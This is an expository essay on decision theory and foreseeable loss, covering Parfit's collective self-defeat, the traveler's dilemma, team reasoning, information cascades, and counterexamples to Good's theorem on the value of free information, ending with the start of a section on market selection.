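Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $5 but eats grass worth $1 to each of the ten. Adding a cow leaves its owner $4 better off whatever the others do. But if everyone adds one, each herder earns $5 and loses $10 worth of grass. The biologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. Traffic can work the same way, with each commuter getting to work faster by car, but everyone getting there more slowly when they all drive than if they had all taken the bus.

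Self-interest requires each herder to add a cow, and herders who follow self-interest foreseeably end up poorer than herders who don't. Still, the case doesn't seem to meet premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss, which requires an available alternative. Only the ten herders together could keep the pasture as it was, because each can decide only about her own cow.

### Direct collective self-defeat

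Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person does worse at achieving the aims it gives her than if nobody had followed it. Since everyone follows the theory successfully, the worse result is not due to mistakes or bad luck. The self-interest theory meets this definition in the prisoner's dilemma.

Unlike Kate the writer and the hitchhiker, who do badly because of their dispositions, the prisoners do badly because of their acts. Parfit argues that the self-interest theory can't defeat a single person this way. It gives her the same aim at all times, so if her acts together make her life go as well as possible, each act must have followed the theory. A theory on which people should pursue their present aims can defeat her this way. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*,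 points out that the Russian nobleman whose gifts cancel out is in a prisoner's dilemma with his older self.

To test whether the self-interest theory fails by its own standard, Parfit imagines two groups who face the same dilemmas. Everyone in one group follows self-interest, while everyone in the other makes the altruistic choice and ends up better off. The altruists say that they do better even in self-interested terms. The self-interested group replies that each altruist could have done better still by being selfish, and is better off only because she gains so much from her companions' irrationality. Parfit thinks both groups have a point, since the altruists do better as a group even though each does worse for herself by choosing altruistically.

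In Parfit's view, the self-interest theory doesn't fail by its own standard, because it is about what each person should do. Although it applies to everyone, it isn't a code for everyone to live by together. If the members of a community had to choose a code to teach in schools, self-interest would lead them to choose some version of morality. But breaking that code might still be best for a pupil at some later point. Parfit thinks morality, by contrast, is essentially a collective code, and that direct collective self-defeat therefore counts against a moral theory.

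Parfit challenges this defence. People who believe in the self-interest theory often object that pursuing one's present aims is self-defeating over time, and he asks why they accept this objection when the losers are one person at different times but reject it when the losers are different people. Anyone who uses money pumps against circular preferences faces a similar question. Gustafsson's answer was that the job candidate wants the same things throughout, while each herder wants her own profit, so a critic can consistently blame the candidate and excuse the herders. This answer doesn't help anyone who wants to condemn the nobleman, because his aims change over time.

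### Whether a theory of individual choice must work for groups

In Gauthier's lecture, an egoist defends himself by saying that he is the victim of other people's choices, not his own. He may even tell everyone that egoism is self-defeating, hoping they will pay for the street lighting while he doesn't. At that time Gauthier answered by recommending constrained maximisation, as in his 1986 theory.

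Gauthier later took the bolder view that staying silent is itself the rational choice. Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, explains the reasoning. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. When both prisoners confess, the outcome isn't Pareto-optimal, because both could have done better. Gauthier found it implausible that people could interact fully rationally and still pass up benefits that would have left nobody worse off. His reasoning applies premise 3 to groups, since the purpose of deliberating is to achieve one's aims, and people who always look for their best reply to one another achieve them less well.

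But Pareto-optimality alone doesn't favour silence. The outcome in which I go free and you serve 12 years is also Pareto-optimal, since no other outcome is better for one of us without being worse for the other. Gauthier's later theory rules out that outcome by prescribing choices that leave everyone better off than if each had chosen the best reply to the others. If I care only about my own sentence, I can agree that such choices would be best for the two of us and still ask why I should make mine. The benefit to us both is a reason for the pair, but I may not share the pair's aims.

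Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory of what people should do. It is consistent to say that each prisoner should confess but that they shouldn't both confess, because the first judgement compares one prisoner's options, taking the other's choice as given, and the second compares pairs of choices. Fullhart thinks only the first kind of judgement should guide action, because it uses everything the person knows about what others will do.

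Suppose a dictator makes 100,000 people wear bracelets that can give them electric shocks. One afternoon the bracelets stop working for a few minutes. If everyone takes theirs off and revolts, they will overthrow the government. If even one person doesn't, the revolt will fail and the government will torture and execute everyone who took part. They have no time to talk. The best plan for the group is obvious, but each person can be almost certain that somebody will lose their nerve, so each should keep the bracelet on.

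A defender of Gauthier can reply that these people have strong evidence that others won't do their part, while two prisoners who know each other to be rational may have no such evidence. But Fullhart's argument about the prisoners doesn't depend on such evidence, because confessing is better for each of them even if the other stays silent.

Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes … Self-Defeating*, argues that every interesting kind of normative theory, including morality, is sometimes self-defeating in this way. If so, a critic who rejects self-interest for this reason would have to reject its rivals too.

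### From 100 down to 2

The economist Kaushik Basu devised a game in which two people reach a bad result through a long series of apparent improvements. His Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes Lucy and Pete, whose airline has damaged the identical antiques they were bringing home. The manager asks each of them to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without consulting the other. If they claim the same amount, he pays it to both. If their claims differ, he pays the lower claim plus $2 to the person who made it, and the lower claim minus $2 to the other.

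Lucy first thinks of claiming 100, which would get her $100 if Pete did the same. Then she notices that 99 would get her $101. Pete will notice this too, and if he claims 99, she can get $100 by claiming 98. If he foresees that and claims 98, she can get $99 by claiming 97. The same reasoning repeats, with each gaining a dollar by claiming one less than the other instead of matching, until both claim 2 and get $2 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of claims at which neither could gain by changing their own claim alone.

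If they could claim only 2 or 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and claiming 2 would dominate. In the full game it doesn't, because if Pete claims 50, Lucy gets $4 by claiming 2 and $51 by claiming 49. She can rule out claiming 100 by looking at the payments, but to rule out 99 she has to believe that Pete has ruled out 100. To rule out 98, she has to believe that he believes she has ruled out 100. She needs 98 such steps to get down to 2. Premise 1 is therefore doubtful here, since self-interest requires the low claim only from people with extraordinary confidence in each other's reasoning.

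Scientific American reports three experiments, and in all of them most players stayed well above the equilibrium:

| Players | Permitted claims | Bonus and penalty | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students in Virginia | 80 to 200 cents | 5 cents | 180 on average |
| Economics students in Virginia | 80 to 200 cents | 80 cents | 120 on average |
| About 2,500 people online, unpaid | $180 to $300 | $5 | 55 per cent claimed 300, and fewer than 1 in 7 claimed 180 |
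| 51 members of the Game Theory Society | $2 to $100 | $2 | of the 45 who chose a single number, 10 claimed 100, 23 claimed 95 to 99 and 3 claimed 2 |

When the students played repeatedly, their claims fell towards 80 if the bonus was large and rose towards 200 if it was small. The game theorists each played against all the others, and the organisers then picked one of them at random to receive 20 times their average payoff. That player had averaged $85 and won $1,700. Someone who always claimed 2 couldn't have averaged more than $4, and so could have won at most $80.

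Some people may claim high amounts because they can't carry out the reasoning. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of contestants on the American game show *The Price Is Right*, who face a problem that backward induction solves. Even with a big prize at stake, contestants don't always solve it. But inability doesn't explain high claims by game theorists, who know how to reason backwards. Most of them presumably expected their colleagues to claim in the high 90s, and the best reply to a claim of 97 is 96.

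Basu suspects that even ruthless players who reason perfectly would make high claims, and he thinks this would be rational. But nobody has been able to state the rule they would be following. If Lucy expects Pete to claim something from 90 to 99, then 98 is always at least as good for her as 99. Once both have ruled out 99, the same reasoning rules out 98, then 97, and so on until no high number is left.

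### Escapes from the dilemma

If the prisoners will meet again, premise 1 may be false, because self-interest may no longer require them to confess. Suppose the sentences are in months, and the police keep arresting the same two burglars. Each stays silent until the other confesses, and always confesses after that. Confessing today saves a burglar 2 months but adds 8 months to his sentence at every later arrest, since he will serve 10 instead of 2. If the chance of another arrest is always more than 20 per cent, he does better by staying silent.

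Repetition doesn't keep the prisoners silent if they know which arrest will be the last. Both will confess then, so neither has anything to gain by staying silent at the arrest before, and so on back to the first. Repetition also does little for large groups. A herder who shares her pasture with thousands of others can't expect them to hold back because she did.

Enforceable agreements also make premise 1 false, because they change the consequences of each choice. If the ten neighbours faced a $5 fine for not paying, paying would be the better choice for each of them, and if the fine worked, nobody would have to pay it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes recommended a sovereign for this purpose in 1651. But somebody has to set up the system, and Parfit observes that helping to do so is another contribution that benefits people whether or not they help. He concludes that groups often need some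 members with moral motives, such as a reluctance to take advantage of others' efforts. If such a person would be unhappy not to pay, paying may no longer be worse for her. If it is still worse for her and she pays anyway, the self-interest theory implies that she is irrational.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed the theory of team reasoning, think people can rationally cooperate even in a one-off dilemma without enforcement. They think a rational person can ask "What should we do?" as well as "What should I do?" Suppose two people each choose High or Low without talking. They get $10 each if both choose High, $1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone would choose High, but standard theory recommends it only to someone who expects the other person to choose it. Even two perfect altruists would have this problem, since Low is the most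 helpful reply to Low. If the two ask "What should we do?", the answer is that both should choose High, so each has a reason to choose it.

Prisoners who ask the same question will stay silent. Defenders of team reasoning accept that people who follow self-interest foreseeably do worse and that a better alternative is available to the pair, but they reject premise 1 as a claim about what rationality requires. Sugden adds that a person has reason to do her part only if she is confident that the others will do theirs. On Bacharach's account, whether someone thinks of herself as part of a "we" depends on how the situation strikes her, not on rational choice. Team reasoning may therefore show that silence can be rational without showing that a prisoner who thinks only of himself is irrational to confess.

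In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a more demanding idea, which he called superrationality. He argued that just as two people who are good at arithmetic will get the same answer to a sum, two perfect reasoners who face the same problem, and know this about each other, will make the same choice. If so, neither can go free at the other's expense. They will each serve either 10 years or 2, so they should stay silent.

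Hofstadter tried a version with money on 20 acquaintances. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen people defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. Everyone would have won $57 if they had all cooperated, but any defector who switched to cooperating alone would have won less.

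A follower of CDT will object that even if two perfect reasoners are bound to agree, neither one's choice influences the other's. EDT supports cooperation without requiring perfect reasoners. Let r be a prisoner's credence that the other will do the same as he does, whichever that is. His expected sentences in years are:

Stay silent: 2r + 12(1 − r) = 12 − 10r

Confess: 10r + 0(1 − r) = 10r

EDT recommends silence if r is above 0.6. He may have no reason to put r that high with a stranger, in which case EDT also recommends confessing. With a near copy of himself, such as a twin who has always decided as he does, r may be close to 1. Two near copies who follow EDT will then serve 2 years each, while two who follow CDT will serve 10 each.

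David Lewis argued in 1979 that this prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. My copy's silence is like the million in the opaque box, and the two years I save by confessing are like the extra $1,000. Followers of EDT deny premise 1, since their theory doesn't require near copies to confess. Followers of CDT accept that they will confess but deny premise 2, because nothing a prisoner does can make his copy stay silent.

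### A loss without a conflict of interest

The prisoners and the herders can gain at one another's expense. In an information cascade, most people may make the wrong choice even though nobody wants anyone else to do badly. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion very slightly favours restaurant A. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was and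 goes to A too, as does everyone after him.

To see how often this happens, suppose the two restaurants are equally likely to be better and each person's tip is right 70 per cent of the time. People see the earlier choices but not the tips behind them, and they toss a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced. The first person follows her tip. The second person makes the same choice as the first if his tip agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.

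Suppose the first two people have gone to A and the third person's tip favours B. The first person's choice is as good as a tip for A. The second person's choice is weaker evidence for A, because it may have come from a coin toss. Together they outweigh the third person's own tip, and A is 57 per cent likely to be better. She goes to A, as she would have with a tip for A, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person and everyone after reason as she did and ignore their own tips.

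If B is in fact the better restaurant, the first two choices can go as follows:

| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both B | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | everyone goes to B |
| Both A | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | everyone goes to A |
| One of each | 21% | the two tips cancel out, and the third person is in the position of the first |

The 0.85 is the chance that the second person follows a first person who chose B. It is the sum of 0.7, the chance that the second person's tip agrees, and half of 0.3, for the coin toss when it doesn't. The 0.65 comes from the same calculation for A. A split starts the process again, so the herd ends up at the wrong restaurant with probability 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25 per cent. This would be about 16 per cent if people followed their own tip when the evidence was balanced. After ten people, the chance that no herd has formed is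 about 1 in 2,400.

A longer queue doesn't help, because people who join a herd reveal nothing about their tips. A herd of a thousand is only slightly more reliable than one person acting on her own tip alone, who would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If 11 people pooled their tips and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and 101 people would be wrong about once in 77,000 times.

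Each person in the queue chooses well. Seeing the earlier choices doesn't harm her and usually makes her more likely to be right. But the queue as a whole predictably does worse, on average, than it could. If the first 11 of 101 people always followed their own tips and the rest went with the majority of those 11, the average share of wrong choices would fall from about 25 per cent to about 10. Anyone who didn't yet know her place in the queue would welcome this arrangement. But the third person would have to accept a 43 per cent chance of a good dinner instead of 57 per cent, for the sake of people behind her. Most of the benefit of revealing her tip goes to others, as with the $5 for the street lighting. As with the herders, the better alternative is available to the group but not to any one member, so a defender of individual rationality can again deny premise 2.

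Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested cascades in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Six students, who didn't know which urn was in use, each drew a ball in private and put it back. They then guessed the urn aloud in turn, and each earned $2 for a correct guess. In some rounds, the earlier guesses made it rational for a student to ignore her own draw. Herds formed in about seven in ten of those rounds, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

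But people herd less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker combined 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that most participants stuck with their own evidence when they would have done better to follow others. On average, they gave up their own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. This cost them money, but it gave the people after them more information. Jacob Goeree and colleagues reported in 2007 that in longer experiments, with queues of 20 or 40 people, herds kept breaking up and forming again. When a herd changed sides, it usually moved from the wrong answer to the right one.

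## When free information leaves a rational agent worse off

Someone who joins a herd outside a restaurant does at least as well, on average, as she would have without seeing the earlier choices. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Anyone who refuses free evidence, or pays to avoid it, therefore seems to take a foreseeable loss, and critics have objected to several theories of choice on these grounds. But the proof depends on assumptions, and when one fails, a rational person may do better by not looking.

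### Why looking normally can't hurt

An investor can take a safe option that pays 50, or a risky one that pays 100 if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Her credence in success is 0.4, so the risky option has an expected value of 40 and she prefers the safe one. Then someone offers her a free test that predicts the outcome correctly 80 per cent of the time, both when the project will succeed and when it will fail.

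| Test result | Chance of this result | Her credence in success afterwards | What she takes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts success | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% | 73% | the risky option | 73 |
| Forecasts failure | 56% | 14% | the safe option | 50 |

Her average payoff is now 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 = 60, so the test is worth 10 to her.

For the general proof, let E be a possible result of looking, and let EU(A given E) be the expected utility of act A after she learns E.

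Without looking: the largest value, over all acts A, of Σ Pr(E) × EU(A given E)

After looking: Σ Pr(E) × the largest value of EU(A given E)

Without looking, she has to pick the same act whatever the result. After looking, she can pick the best act for each result, so her average can't be lower. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that wants to maximize people's total after-tax income and may set a different tax scheme in each American state. The total can't be lower than under the best national scheme, because the government could always use that scheme in every state.

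The proof assumes that:

- looking doesn't change how good any of the options is
- her decision to look neither affects nor gives evidence about anything else that matters to the payoffs
- she is certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly
- she has exact credences and maximises expected utility
- exactly one of the possible results is true, and she will know which

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives a simple case in which learning something changes the agent's options. A reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, and she can find out who the villain is before she picks a book. She should refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel. If reading the novel with a known ending counts as a different act, then the information wasn't free, because learning it took away the better act.

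Doubts about one's own reasoning can also justify refusing free information. If the investor read the test backwards, she would take the risky option when it forecast failure and the safe one when it forecast success, and her payoff would average 30. She should turn the test down if she thinks the chance of her doing this is more than one third. The agent is at fault here, but for how she would reason later rather than for refusing.

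### When other people respond to what she knows

Ann and Ben play a game with a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ann names a colour aloud, and then Ben names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not it is right. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither Ann nor Ben has seen the card, Ben should name the colour Ann didn't, because an even chance of $6 is worth $3 and copying her is worth $2. Ann also averages $3. If Ann looks at the card and Ben knows it, naming the true colour is never worse for her than lying, and it is better if Ben names the other colour. Ben therefore expects her to tell the truth and copies her, so they get $2 each. Ann should decline to look, and should pay up to $1 for Ben to see her decline.

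She loses because Ben knows she has looked. If she could look in secret, he would name the other colour and she would get $6. Liu finds the same pattern in another game in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, where a player prefers to stay ignorant unless she can become informed while her opponent still believes she is ignorant.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the game in which Ann has looked and the game in which she hasn't are different games, and instead compares situations within one larger game. Suppose Ben has a credence of q that Ann has looked. If q is below 1/3, he names the other colour, and Ann gets $6 if she has looked and $3 on average if she hasn't. If q is above 1/3, he copies her, and she gets $2 either way. So whatever Ben believes, Ann is no worse off for having looked.

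This explains the loss but doesn't remove it, because Ann often can't inform herself without changing what others believe about her. According to *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997), information can help everyone in a game, help only the person who gets it, help only the person who doesn't, or hurt them all. The exceptions are games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and the players share the same beliefs. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that, unless the allowed changes are restricted, some small change to almost any game would give a player more information but a lower payoff.

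This case doesn't count against Ann or against expected utility theory, which tells her not to look. If someone makes her look, she earns less than an ignorant player would because of the situation she is in. Premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss doesn't hold then, because she can no longer get the ignorant player's $3.

### When a predictor has anticipated the choice

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor has forecast whether she will pay and which boxes she will take.

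A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) knows that if she saw inside the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whatever she saw. So if she doesn't pay $1 to avoid seeing inside, she expects to find the box empty and leave with $1,000. If she pays, she will take only the opaque box and almost certainly leave with $999,999, so she pays. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes in either case, so she keeps her dollar and probably leaves with $1,000.

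Good's formula gives the wrong value for looking here because it uses the agent's present credences. As Schwarz points out, someone who is convinced that she will refuse to look and then take one box is almost certain that the box is full. The value of looking therefore comes out at about $1,001,000. But looking would be excellent evidence that the box is empty.

The agent loses the dollar voluntarily, since she could have kept it and taken only the opaque box whatever she saw. She pays because she knows she wouldn't do that. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging to EDT than John's payment for less alarming news about his torture. She pays to avoid a later choice that she already disapproves of, whereas John's payment didn't affect any later choice.

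Critics can still blame the theory, though they will disagree about where it goes wrong. A causal theorist will say she should have wanted both boxes all along, since she would take both whether she saw a million or nothing. A defender of functional decision theory (FDT) will say she should take one box even after looking, and then she wouldn't need protection.

Followers of CDT sometimes refuse free evidence too. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a woman would take if she had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this hands her a note naming the box with the dollar, and she is 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If she reads it, she will follow it and get 90 cents on average. If she leaves it unread, she will get the dollar. The proof leaves this out because the value of an uninformed choice is calculated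 from her credence in each box separately, which might be 50 per cent, although she knows that whichever box she takes will contain the dollar. She loses nothing by refusing, and her refusal doesn't count against CDT, because her situation rewards uninformed choices.

### When she gives bad outcomes more weight

A follower of CDT could stay out of trouble in Spencer's second room if she were risk-averse in a way that squared her chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this kind of risk aversion.

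Suppose the investor squares her chances. If the test forecasts success, her credence in success is 73 per cent, and the risky option is worth 0.727² × 100, or about 53. She would then choose it over the safe option, which is worth 50. But before the test, she can see that acting on its forecast would give her an 88 per cent chance of at least 50 and a 32 per cent chance of 100. She values this at 0.88² × 50 + 0.32² × 50, or about 44. This is less than 50, so she refuses the test and takes the safe option. The test would raise her average payoff to 60, but she cares more about the 12 per cent chance that it would mislead her and leave her with nothing.

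Some common preferences give us some reason to take such a theory seriously. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing in each.

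Expected utility theory also has strange implications. Ahmed and Salow note one for an agent who values extra money less the richer she is. If she always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, then according to the theory she should turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

A critic will reply that the investor would pay 1 to avoid the test and then take the safe option, leaving her with 49, when she could have had 50 by taking the test and ignoring it. Ahmed and Salow point to replies familiar from debates about money pumps. One is that she couldn't have had the 50, because she knows she would gamble after a good forecast.

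Refusing free evidence may be plainly irrational even if no one exploits the refusal, but Buchak observes that evidence can mislead, and the theories disagree about how much that risk should matter. She also suggests that refusing seems odd because it is irrational for someone who wants only accurate beliefs, though Catrin Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that people who accept her view of risk can't give this explanation. If refusing is a mistake, the fault lies with the theory, since the investor follows the theory correctly. The charge of irrationality will mostly persuade people who already accept expected utility theory, or who apply premise 3 (that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative) to a whole series of choices.

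### Evidence that makes credences vaguer

In Elga's example, an onlooker watches a stranger pull toothpaste and a jellyfish out of a bag. She has no exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Suppose someone also tosses a fair coin out of her sight, and she can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Her credence in heads is exactly 50 per cent, so she expects to gain $10 by buying the ticket.

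Before she buys it, an assistant who has seen both the coin and the next object offers to tell her whether they "match". They match if the coin landed heads and the object is toothpaste, or if the coin landed tails and the object is something else.

| | Her credence in heads | Expected gain from the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | 50% | $10 |
| Hears that they match | 10% to 80% | −$30 to $40 |
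| Hears that they don't match | 20% to 90% | −$20 to $50 |

If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the object is toothpaste, so her credence in heads becomes as vague as her credence in toothpaste. If they don't match, the coin landed heads exactly when the object isn't toothpaste, so her credence in heads becomes just as vague. Her range of credences in heads gets wider whatever she learns, which statisticians call dilation.

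Suppose she judges each option by the least favourable credence in her range, the rule that protected the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. She will then decline the ticket whatever the assistant tells her. She can foresee this, so she should be willing to pay up to $10 not to be told. Unlike Ann, she can't avoid the loss by keeping her knowledge secret. Liu shows that in a game where credences dilate, a player may prefer ignorance even if the opponent would never find out that the player had learned anything.

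The situation is ordinary, so the problem lies in the theory. Elga would attribute it to vague credences, but the cautious rule is also responsible. If the onlooker may choose any option that some credence in her range favours, she may still buy the ticket after hearing the news, so the news needn't leave her worse off. Ahmed and Salow note that some theories of imprecise credence may keep a weak version of Good's theorem.

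### Evidence that she can't identify exactly

Ahmed and Salow also give a case with exact credences and ordinary expected utility, which they adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has a single hand and no markings. The hand can point in 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can tell where it points only to within one position, so if it points at 53, her evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

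She can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the number is odd, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it is even. If she doesn't look, each ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand points at 53. Two of the three numbers she can't rule out are even, so she buys the ticket on even and loses 60 cents. Wherever the hand points, she will buy the losing ticket if she looks. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look.

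Good's proof doesn't apply because the possible results overlap. "52, 53 or 54" and "51, 52 or 53" are both true when the hand points at 53.

Ahmed and Salow conclude that she has the evidence "52, 53 or 54" without knowing that she has it. She gets this evidence only when the hand points at 53, so if she knew she had it, she should be able to infer the hand's exact position. She would then have read the clock more precisely than her eyesight allows. Ahmed and Salow admit that it is natural to think people can always tell what their evidence is, but their description of the clock is also natural, and the two can't both be right.

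She might still avoid the loss by noticing that she favours the ticket on even numbers and buying the other one. A variant of the case rules this out. Suppose she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd, long enough to read it exactly, but can't detect the extra time. She then favours the ticket on odd numbers whatever the clock shows, so she learns nothing about the number by noticing which ticket she favours. She wins 40 cents half the time and loses 60 cents the other half, so looking costs her 10 cents on average.

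A more practical objection is that someone who glances at a clock will be most confident of the middle position. If she were 80 per cent confident of the true position, she would buy the winning ticket and profit from looking. Looking leaves her worse off only if she gives each neighbouring position a credence above 25 per cent. Ahmed and Salow reply that perception could easily work this way, and nobody thought the advice to "look before you leap" depended on whether it does.

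They propose a safer principle: a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. For example, she could program a computer that reads the clock hand exactly, and have it buy the ticket on odd numbers if the number is odd and the ticket on even numbers if it is even. She would then gain 40 cents. She can't lose by programming it, because she could always tell it to ignore the clock. The investor who squares her chances can accept this principle too. Looking is usually a good way to make an act depend on the facts, but it fails when the looker will respond to them badly by her own earlier standards. If the description of the clock is right, she reasons faultlessly and loses because her eyesight is limited.

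### Rational people who drift apart

Students who go to a liberal university can often predict that they will become more liberal. On the standard account, a rational person can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction, because her present credence must equal the average of those she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each. The investor's possible credences of 73 and 14 per cent average to her original 40 when weighted this way.

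In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that the standard account fails when people can't be sure how to respond to their evidence. In his example, Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin. She then has seven seconds to work out whether an English word fits a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET (PLANET). A word fits if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. When a word fits, she finds it half the time.

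| | Chance | Credence in heads on the standard account | Credence in heads on Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| A word fits but she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| No word fits | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard account, all she learns is whether she found a word. Dorst thinks that a string with a hidden word also looks slightly word-like, and that she should respond to this even though she can't be sure whether she is seeing it. Her credence is then more accurate when she misses a word and no less accurate otherwise. Her expected error, by the squared measure used for the two weather forecasters, falls from 0.5 before the search to 0.17, compared with 0.33 on the standard account. Yet she expects her credence in heads to rise, because it is easier to recognise that a word fits than that none does.

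Thomas faces the same task, except that a word fits if the coin landed tails. He expects his credence in heads to fall to 42 per cent on average. In an experiment, the final credence in heads averaged 58 per cent for people in Haley's position and 36 per cent for people in Thomas's. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but always easy to interpret. Their credences diverged much less.

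Suppose Haley and Thomas do this with many coins. Haley can predict that she will become confident that more than half landed heads, and Thomas can predict that he will become confident of the opposite. Dorst suggests that politics works similarly. One person's surroundings make her better at recognising evidence that guns increase safety, and another's make him better at recognising evidence that they don't. Each becomes a better judge of individual facts, but they end up disagreeing strongly about whether guns increase safety.

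Haley is about 50 per cent confident at the start that more than half of the coins landed heads. If she ends up 90 per cent confident whatever happened, her expected error on this question rises from 0.5 to 0.82. By her initial standards, the whole series of searches harms her. Dorst accepts this, and also accepts that the series fails the strictest test of a rational change of belief, which is that she should expect the change to improve her decisions on every question.

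Dorst therefore proposes a weaker test, which only requires the agent to expect an improvement on the questions she should care about. This allows her to forget the letters after each search while remembering how confident she became. If she remembered the letters, her doubts about how to interpret the old strings would accumulate until another search was no longer worth doing. If she forgets them, she always expects the next search to make her more accurate about the coins and the later ones to make her less accurate. After the next search, she expects the one that follows to help too. Dorst compares this to Hedden's diachronic tragedies.

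The main objection is that this drift depends on vagueness about what Haley observes. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that she either notices that a string looks word-like or doesn't. If she notices, she should already have a credence about how often this happens when a word fits and when none does. Once she has credences for every combination, her possible later credences must average 50 per cent again. Moreover, in Dorst's model only strings with a hidden word look word-like, so noticing this should make her certain of heads, not 67 per cent confident. Dorst replies that people can respond to a feature without being sure it is there, much as someone can be humble without knowing it.

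A reader of the essay tries to show that a trader could profit from the drift. With Haley's numbers, the trader would pay her 50 cents now for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. After her search, he would buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails at the price she then considers fair, which averages 42 cents. He would therefore pay about 92 cents on average for a guaranteed dollar. This isn't a Dutch book, because when the coin lands tails, she charges 67 cents for the second ticket and he loses 17 cents. But by her own initial credences, she should expect to lose about 8 cents a round. Dorst's tests protect her only when the terms of an offer don't depend on the credence she ends up with.

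According to the essay, people's beliefs may well drift like this in practice, because nobody can keep track of credences about every possible observation, but the drift is evidence that "one's rationality is falling short" somewhere. On this view, the loss counts against Haley's rationality. If Dorst is right, however, she responds correctly to every string and still foreseeably ends up less accurate about the coins as a whole. Premise 3 would then be false of a series of changes in belief, and her loss would come from her limited memory and her inability to tell exactly what her evidence supports.

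## Whether consistent choosers get richer in markets, experiments and evolution

A trader who bet against Haley, whose credence in heads tends to rise, could expect to gain about 8 cents a round. Many economists have assumed that markets are full of such traders, and that people who choose badly lose money to them until they have little left. If so, many real people suffer the foreseeable, avoidable loss described in premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss. But "worse off" could mean having less money or getting less of what one wants, and the evidence for each often differs.

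### The selection argument

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car and pick their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving, even if no driver knew. Alchian thought that competition selects firms in the same way, since those that happen to make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that speculators can generally destabilise prices only by buying high and selling low, which loses them money.

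Other economists extended this reasoning to beliefs, arguing that traders with false beliefs lose money to traders with accurate ones, whose beliefs then determine prices. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, credits Alchian and Friedman with this market selection hypothesis, but Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, think Friedman should not be credited.

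### Earning more by being wrong

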